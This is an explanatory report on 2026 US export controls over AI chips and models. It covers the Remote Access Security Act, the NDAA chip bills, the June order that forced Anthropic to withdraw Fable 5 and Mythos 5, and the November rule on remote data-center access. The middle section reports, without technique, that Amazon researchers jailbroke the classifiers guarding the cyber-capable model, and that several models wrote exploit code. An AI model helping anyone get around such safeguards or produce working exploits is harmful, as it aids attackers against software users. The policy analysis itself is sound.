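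BIS would make most of the important decisions. The bill does not name any chip, country or amount of computing power, and it sets no policy for reviewing license applications. Latham & Watkins notes that BIS could require licenses for remote use of many kinds of controlled items, or only for particular items, users or purposes. The Commerce Department would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed about the risk a planned regulation addresses, how the regulation would work and how it might affect the economy, but would not need their approval.

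Representative Michael Baumgartner, who supported the bill, told House colleagues that it was about people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and listed uses such as surveillance and training models for weapons of mass destruction. The bill's text is broader and contains neither list. A German bank that runs its software on a server in Virginia is also a foreign person with remote access, and would be unaffected only if the Secretary had made no determination or BIS had written no rule about it.

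Baumgartner's list of uses is closer to the Senate version, which Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025. It refers to training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. If BIS had to show one of those purposes, it would struggle to restrict an ordinary commercial developer. The 2024 bill, by contrast, also included remote access to quantum computers.

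### The case for the bill and against it

Representative Bill Huizenga summarized the sponsors' argument as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". If the government restricts chips because of the models people can train on them, it makes little sense to let people train the same models on chips they rent remotely. This is a strong argument for treating sales and rentals consistently, but it does not settle whether the original restriction works, or how much computing power a customer should be able to rent before a restriction applies.

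Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, added that Biden's controls must have been working because China and Russia tried so hard to get around them. Those efforts show only that both countries wanted the technology. He also criticized Trump for dropping the Diffusion Rule without replacing it, which was a fair description in January 2026, before BIS wrote its rule on remote access.

No one spoke against the bill in that debate, including the 22 members who voted no. One objection raised elsewhere is that the bill is too broad. The authority it grants would cover software as well as chips, and lawyers expect compliance costs for companies with no connection to AI or China. Latham & Watkins advises cloud customers to plan for a sudden loss of service while a license application is pending. Baker McKenzie is somewhat less concerned, because it reads the required determination as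 a sign that the law might not affect every online service.

Another objection to restricting rentals builds on Egan and Heim's point that rented computing power is easier to control than exported chips. If Chinese developers can no longer rent, some may turn to smugglers or to Huawei, and the United States would lose the revenue and the ability to cut them off. This argument is persuasive only where the provider knows its customer and would act on an American request. A foreign data center that earns most of its income from one Chinese client has little reason to look into that client or act on such a request.

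Foreign providers might also buy fewer American chips if they came with permanent restrictions on customers. For now there are few good alternatives to Nvidia at this scale, so the risk is greater for future data centers than for those already under construction.

BIS's November 2026 rule on large rentals to Chinese customers relies on a disputed reading of "in-country transfer". A new statute would give BIS explicit authority over such rentals. It could also cover data centers inside the United States, where no such transfer takes place. On December 8 Senator Tom Cotton, a cosponsor of the Senate version, pressed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about Chinese companies' use of those data centers. In his letter, quoted in CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms*, he argued that a data center's location "should not determine whether safeguards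 on advanced American technology apply".

### The Senate and the defense bill

The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not received a vote in the full Senate by early December 2026. Its supporters could also try to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on December 3 to attach three other export control bills to the defense bill.

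The main bill is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. According to Faisal, it also includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by requiring Commerce to write rules that make companies either track where exported AI chips are or monitor inventories of them. On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment.

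Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, had described a more limited provision on remote access in July. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the Commerce Department would have to certify, before approving licenses for less advanced chips, that the exports would not give unauthorized parties remote access. Unlike the Remote Access Security Act, this condition on chip sales would not by itself give BIS power over rentals of chips already abroad.

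*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the three bills in July. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that Congress should leave chip provisions out of the defense bill because they would hurt the American industry. Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure in 2025, with White House support.

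Negotiators released the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on December 8. The bill contains all three acts, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The article's summary does not mention remote access. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers.

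## June 2026: an export order against foreign use of AI models

In June 2026, while the Remote Access Security Act was still pending in the Senate, the Commerce Department used existing export law to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic AI models over the internet. The order applied to people from every foreign country, including allies. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

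### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each conversation, blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack, as well as many harmless ones that looked similar.

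Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards). After the government heard about it, senior officials held several tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

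At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual license before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The requirement explicitly included deemed exports, meaning releases to foreign people inside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it switched off both models that night.

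Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

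By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick tied lifting the controls to such commitments.

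### The stated reasons

Lutnick's first letter cited legal provisions but gave no facts. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest explanation the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get around the guardrails between Fable and Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

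Other officials gave different reasons. One said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported concern that people in China had accessed Mythos, though it was unclear which organization had done so or how. A better classifier for Fable would not have solved either problem. Since Lutnick lifted the order soon after Anthropic introduced one, Sacks's explanation fits the outcome best.

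Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic also disputed the account of the negotiations. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the company says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

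On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When the company repeated the tasks on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

If those results are right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers. No American license requirement could stop someone in China from using Kimi. In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one developer and whether his department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

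Defenders of the order were more concerned with what else the jailbreak might let users do. Amazon's examples show only what its researchers tried, and the model behind the safeguards was Mythos. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which covers both positions, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because the government can stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

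That is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days while experts examine the evidence, but it becomes weaker if they find that the jailbreak is narrow. Anthropic reports that nobody had found a way to unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published evidence of a wider bypass, so outsiders can examine only Anthropic's technical case.

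### What would the export be?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the text goes to a data center, the model produces an answer, and the answer is sent back. The model's weights stay on the server. The order is lawful only if this exchange involves the export, reexport or transfer of something the law controls.

The weights are the easiest part of the model to fit into export law. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, regards them as the actual technology, much like a chip design. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents, since ordinary users never receive the weights.

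Rozenshtein also considers whether the models' answers could be controlled exports. Working attack code might count as technology under the EAR if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, and an answer clearly crosses the border when it reaches a user abroad. On this theory, however, the need for a license would depend on the content of each answer, and most people ask Fable about things other than attack code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use.

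The letter treated a foreigner's use of the model as a "release" of it, the EAR's term for showing someone controlled technology or source code. In a 2014 opinion still on its website, BIS had advised that running a program on a seller's server does not export the program. The Harvard essay points out that BIS also wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the weights, the source code or the design.

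The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. If using a model can transfer much of its ability, giving someone access looks more like a release. The Harvard essay argues in reply that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. Distillation also takes a huge number of queries, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on asking one question.

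Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported abilities give that concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict foreigners of every nationality. A deemed export to a Canadian counts as an export to Canada, which is not one of the listed countries. The government would have to argue that giving any foreigner access creates a risk of diversion to a listed country.

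The other provision, in ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told another House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. His explanation concerned how BIS issues letters to individual companies and did not really answer the question about the statute.

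Commerce had a control written for AI models, the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, but it was unenforced and did not cover access to a running model.

The Harvard essay argues that IEEPA is an even weaker basis than the EAR, partly because a model's answers arguably fall under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

Commentators were divided on the order's legality but leaned against the broadest reading. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face but doubted that remote use is itself an export. Loveless gave the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. That argument supports controlling a model's weights more than controlling their use. Mayer Brown observed that Lutnick appears to assume in his letter that BIS already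 had the authority over remote use that the Remote Access Security Act would add.

### A letter to one company

Lawyers call a notice like Lutnick's an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that certain transactions now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, by a former State Department legal adviser, explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a broader rule. A letter takes effect at once, and the government does not make it public. Anthropic itself announced the directive, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

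The chip controls are published rules, so any designer can calculate a chip's TPP and find out whether it needs a license for China. BIS also answers public comments on how the test works. The Anthropic letter named two products and set no threshold, so another developer with a similar model could not know whether its model would be restricted too. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category for new technologies once it has identified the technical properties that concern it.

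The government can issue a letter quickly, whereas a rule that takes months to write would come too late to stop attackers from using a jailbreak they could adopt overnight. But the need for speed justifies skipping public comment only at the beginning, and the government could have published its reasons and criteria in the following weeks.

Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. It could apply for the license or appeal within the department whose head had signed the letter. ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to sue federal agencies. A challenger can still argue in court that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

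Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 (The Next Web (2026)). It asked the court to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the suit largely moot.

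The outcome would have been uncertain. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned that Commerce could win, because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. It cited the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which some lawyers had expected courts to strike down quickly. A federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one in September.

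### Sorting users by nationality

A website can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address, but not their citizenship. Under the EAR, a French engineer in Boston is a foreign person unless she has permanent residency or protected status. Her American colleague is not, but his use of Fable on a trip to Berlin would apparently have needed a license too, because the letter covered every foreign destination as well as every foreign person. Anthropic would have had to check each user's location and legal status, and check again whenever a user traveled.

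Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At the $39 per account that BIS had assumed in its 2024 proposal for cloud companies, checking just 100 million of them would cost:

100,000,000 × $39 = $3.9 billion

Automated checks would be far cheaper, but a company could hardly have built them in 90 minutes.

Even a perfect check of account holders would miss many users. Companies build models into their own products and internal tools, and a request may come from an automated program working for several people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned on Mondaq that a business could need controls on every system that sends data to a restricted model, and on foreign employees and contractors who use it indirectly. In Legion's case, Anthropic's customer was American, but some of the people using the model through it were in Canada.

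The 2024 proposal avoided most of this difficulty because it did not require a cloud provider to establish the nationality of each employee who logged in to a company's account. BIS's headquarters test for chips also applies to companies, which are far fewer than users and change ownership less often than users change location.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that excluding them could deprive the company of some of the researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak, and that a lasting rule like this would make it very hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad. The June 26 letter let these employees use Mythos 5 again but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. On a literal reading, foreign researchers at Anthropic could then work with the less protected version of the model but not the one whose safeguards had caused the dispute.

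Restricting access by nationality also fit the stated danger poorly, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the letter did not mention. Sacks said the administration had wanted Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it for everyone. Export law gave Commerce a claim to authority only over foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so the order had the effect of a recall.

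### Early access and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework intended to address such risks from "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials help choose. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

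Trump had postponed an earlier version. According to Lawfare, Sacks reportedly called him that morning to pass on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. On the day Trump signed the final order, the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the order's rejection of licensing but warned that the review could still become a way to control releases.

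OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the release at the government's request, as a short-term step toward a wider one, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Information reported that the government was approving customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. On July 8 the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

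Officials finished the framework in early August and showed it to selected companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it and described participation as voluntary. According to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This exemption is practical because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, but it also lets a developer avoid the review by giving up all control over who uses its model.

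### Voluntary review or licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It contends that the export order, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Critics on the right made similar arguments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system "de facto involuntary", and the free-market R Street Institute described the Fable directive as the mandatory preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed.

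The June 12 letter imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. OpenAI needed no license for GPT-5.6 and could have released the model to everyone without breaking any known rule. But it had just seen a competitor lose two products within hours, and it could expect a similar letter if it refused the government's request.

The administration's case rests on that legal difference. The executive order rules out mandatory approval, and officials described export controls as a last resort for a company that would not cooperate. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But he also said at the same hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. This is close to what the critics allege. No court has endorsed the reading of export law behind this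 threat, but a developer would have to go without revenue from its best model while it challenged that reading in court.

Some critics also suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over the company's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. OpenAI had no such dispute with the government but still faced limits on GPT-5.6, which suggests that retaliation wasn't the full explanation. It can't be ruled out, though, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order.

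Many critics accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants Congress to create that power through a transparent process based on technical facts, and the Center for American Progress wants a temporary power subject to disclosure and judicial review. The framework met neither condition in its first months. Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 13, 2026) that the administration had still not released the framework, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments.

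## November 2026: the rule on remote access

BIS's rule on rented computing power is public, unlike its framework for reviewing AI models, so data center operators can tell from the text whether their business needs a license. BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, writes that BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", a form agencies often reserve for emergencies because it takes effect before the public has commented. BIS cited ECRA as its authority for skipping the usual notice. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but must comply in the meantime.

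The 132-page document adds a control on what data centers do with advanced chips and another on shipping the chips to five countries. It also tightens the checks that chip factories make on their customers and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

### The control on data centers

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS has applied this headquarters test to buyers since 2023 and now applies it to the buyers' customers as well. A Japanese company in Osaka therefore needs a license for new chips if it plans to rent enough of them to a developer in Hangzhou.

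According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover separately sold high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip.

BIS included indirect access, which deals with the most obvious way around the rule. Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Dubai, which rents them to a developer in Beijing. The data center is still indirectly providing the developer with computing power, so the data center's supplier needs a license if the supplier knows about the arrangement. The control also covers access "to or for" a Chinese company, which seems to include a foreign firm that trains a model on a Chinese client's behalf, even if the client never logs in.

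Suppliers cannot use the EAR's usual allowance for foreign goods with little American content if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because a controlled American chip stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a machine. The allowance would rarely have applied to AI servers anyway, since chips usually account for most of a server's price, but it could have applied to a larger system in which the chips were a minor component.

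BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, reasoning that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends on how the chips are used, regardless of who rents them. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs recommender systems but also develops large language models, which are not exempt. A data center's operator may find it hard to tell the two apart, because both can involve training on many chips at once and a customer could switch from one to the other without changing its contract.

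BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case. It is stricter about purchases, for which it kept a presumption of denial in January 2026 for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese group that wants to use 1,000 H100s in Malaysia therefore has a better chance of getting permission if it rents them than if it buys them. This makes some sense, because the owner of rented chips can cut off a customer who breaks the license conditions. How much better the chance is will depend on the officials who review the applications, and outsiders may learn little about their decisions because ECRA makes applications confidential.

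### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A "significant volume" means access to chips with a total TPP of more than 12 million. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

These chips would fill about 95 ordinary servers. Far fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of them are enough, and three full racks of 72 exceed it. The best-known rentals from before the rule were far larger, with INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta at about seven times the threshold and a cluster in Osaka whose main user was Tencent at 45 times.

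At 16 bits, the threshold is equivalent to 12,000,000 ÷ 16, or 750,000 trillion operations a second, on any type of chip. A customer who trains a model for 90 days on that much computing power, at 40 percent of the theoretical speed, gets:

750,000 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about one fortieth of the 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule. At the same pace, a run would take more than ten years to reach that threshold.

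A customer just below the limit could still train a capable model, though one well behind the best of 2026. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, so 2.3 × 10^24 operations are enough to train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 13 trillion tokens. The customer could also adapt someone else's open model, test ideas for a larger run, or serve a finished model to the public.

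The threshold measures capacity, not total use. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for one day is above it, while one who rents 700 for three years stays below it and gets more than 700 times as much computation. BIS could have avoided this only by measuring total operations, as Biden's order did. But a data center operator can count the chips before signing a contract and learns the number of operations only afterwards, often imprecisely.

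A customer might also split its work between providers. The rule partly addresses this by adding up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia must count them together if it runs them as one system.

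The rule seems less likely to catch a developer who rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies. No company exceeds the threshold, and each may be unaware of the others. If the developer joined the clusters over the internet, BIS could argue that they had become linked, but the providers might not notice. The arrangement would be awkward for one large training run, because connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data center. Methods that reduce communication help, but they make training somewhat less efficient. However, five clusters of 700 chips are almost as good as one of 3,500 for small experiments, generating training data or serving users.

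The rule also leaves some doubt about how to count several customers in one building. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, their total is above the threshold but each company is far below it. When BIS describes the control in the preamble, it refers to "an entity" from the listed countries and, a few lines later, to "companies". Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on both the threshold and how customers are aggregated. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for customers from the listed countries from the rest.

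### Chips that are already abroad

The control also covers later changes of use, because AI chips stay in service for years and a data center's customers can change several times. If a Malaysian company buys 3,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai, it needs a license before the new contract starts. BIS puts this duty on the owner or operator of the data center, or on any other party that makes the transfer. A company that bought the chips second-hand has the same duty, even though it made no promises to the original seller.

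Data centers that were serving such customers above the threshold before BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. A pending application would apparently not be enough. Those without a license by then must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster mentions a separate 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect.

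The 90-day provision may be the most important part of the rule in the short term, because it applies to the large clusters that Chinese developers were already using. BIS's legal position is also weakest on this provision.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS restricted rentals without the Remote Access Security Act by requiring a license to deliver a chip or change its use. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule "materially narrows" but does not entirely overturn the exemption for cloud services that BIS had recognized since 2009.

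The argument is strong for new deliveries but weaker for chips that arrived earlier. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport whatever the buyer does with the chips, and BIS has often based the license requirement for a shipment on the buyer's plans, as in its 2022 control on items for Chinese supercomputers. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

A later change of customer is a harder case, because BIS has to treat it as a new end use and therefore as an in-country transfer. The data center could reply that it still uses the chips to rent out computing power, as it did before, and that the chips never left its possession. It could also point to BIS's 2023 statement that repairs at the owner's premises were not a transfer as long as the owner kept possession and control.

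BIS can reasonably answer that the statute lists end use and end user separately, so a transfer must be possible even when the same company keeps the item. BIS had hinted at this reading in May 2025, when it warned cloud providers about training models for weapons programs and military intelligence. But it had never applied the reading to ordinary commercial customers, and Senator McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, did not believe that BIS had such authority. His opinion would not bind a court, since courts give little weight to what legislators later say about an older law. But the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. A new statute would remove the doubt about BIS's authority.

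For services that began before the rule, there may have been no change of use. A cluster that served a Shanghai developer on November 18 was doing the same work on November 20. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claim about the legal status of such earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS's own earlier guidance supports the data centers, because on May 31 the agency told them that bona fide operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop their ongoing activities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Wiley likewise reads the earlier rules as not barring such rentals.

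Some operators might have another defense. If a company's chips went from Taiwan to Malaysia in 2023, American law may not have covered them at the time, because the foreign direct product rule did not yet apply to every destination. BIS would have to show that the chips became subject to the EAR later.

Few data center operators are likely to test these arguments in court, because an operator that won a lawsuit about its existing chips could still be unable to buy new ones. BIS threatens to restrict future exports to them, and it has wide discretion to do so even if it could not punish a company for its past business.

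### Data centers in the United States

BIS wrote in the preamble that the control applies to data centers "wherever located", which most plausibly means in any foreign country. The preamble also describes the targets as "overseas" and "foreign" data centers, and the structure of the law supports the same reading. The control requires a license for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Nvidia does none of these when it delivers chips from a warehouse in California to a data center in Texas, because ECRA defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Bringing chips from Taiwan into the United States is not a reexport either.

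A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor could therefore move the work to an American cloud company's servers in Virginia, as long as no sanctions or weapons rules apply. Senator Cotton complained about this gap to the Treasury in December. American courts and investigators can reach the provider directly, and the government could use IEEPA to forbid the business, which makes the gap less dangerous. But no general rule requires the provider to identify the developer, because BIS's 2024 proposal on customer checks never took effect. For now, the November rule gives Chinese customers a reason to prefer data centers in the United States.

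American companies operating abroad need the same permission as local providers. For example, Microsoft would need it to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a company from Beijing.

### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The second control now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them to a new owner within one of these countries, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS describes the risk of diversion there as "higher-than-normal". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

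Four of the five countries on the list are in Southeast Asia, where most of the publicly reported smuggling routes and a large share of the rentals have been. Brazil is a less obvious choice. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted in 2025 that smugglers might move to Latin America or India if BIS put controls on Southeast Asia, and BIS may be trying to get ahead of that shift. For the same reason, the list will probably grow.

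The requirement does not apply to buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In return, the government wants monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster notes that the company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must submit these reports.

The exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. Amazon can fill a new data center in Jakarta as fast as Nvidia delivers, while an Indonesian competitor has to wait for BIS to decide on its application and may not get what it asked for. A company with American headquarters is likely to answer a subpoena, but its chips could still be diverted, especially as several of the people prosecutors have accused of smuggling worked for an American server maker. The reports should help BIS detect diversion, because it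 can compare what a company received with what an inspector later finds.

### Chip factories and what remains of the Diffusion Rule

A Chinese developer would not need Nvidia's chips if it could design its own and have TSMC make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to help prevent this. It applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and to the firms that package and test the chips. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centers unless the designer is on a list of approved companies or has a special authorization. Other designers can overcome the presumption with evidence, for example if a trusted packager confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

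The November rule leaves designers with fewer ways to do this if they or their ultimate parent are in a country where AI chips need a license. Those countries now appear to include the five newly listed ones, so a Singapore startup that designs an advanced chip for cars may have more to prove than it did in October. BIS wants to stop companies from certain countries from using advanced factories elsewhere without BIS knowing, which could happen if a designer in Singapore were working for a client in Shanghai.

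BIS also finally repealed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, along with several license exceptions and the separate EAR classification for AI model weights. License requirements again apply to shorter lists of countries. Exporters need no license to send H100s to a Polish or Swiss company for local customers, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have counted those chips toward a national limit.

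One of the two surviving parts of the old rule is a license exception for manufacturing. The law firm Hogan Lovells says it permits sending controlled items to private companies for certain purposes. The exception lets chips move between the factories, packagers and server makers that build them into finished products.

The other, more important provision comes from the Diffusion Rule, in which BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to goods "destined to any location worldwide". For chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a country such as Japan, the new control on data centers largely depends on this extension. The Trump administration's rule therefore relies on the broadest part of a Biden rule that the administration had dismissed as a burden on American companies and an insult to allies.

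### Who has to check what

BIS expects "robust due diligence" from data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters, including checks on whether anyone from Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Ownership alone does not trigger the data center control, so renting to a developer whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore needs no license even if a Chinese fund holds 30 percent of it. But a careful supplier would ask what else the fund provides, because a company set up to hide a Chinese parent might have much the same paperwork.

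Before shipping, a chip seller has to find out who will own the data center and whom it plans to serve. The data center's operator has to know where each large customer's ultimate parent is and how much computing power the customer can use. If the operator sells through resellers, it also needs to know about their customers, and if it relies on the exception for recommender systems, it needs some evidence of what the chips are being used for. It has to keep checking, because a new contract, a reseller's new client or the sale of a customer to a Chinese group could take the data center over the threshold.

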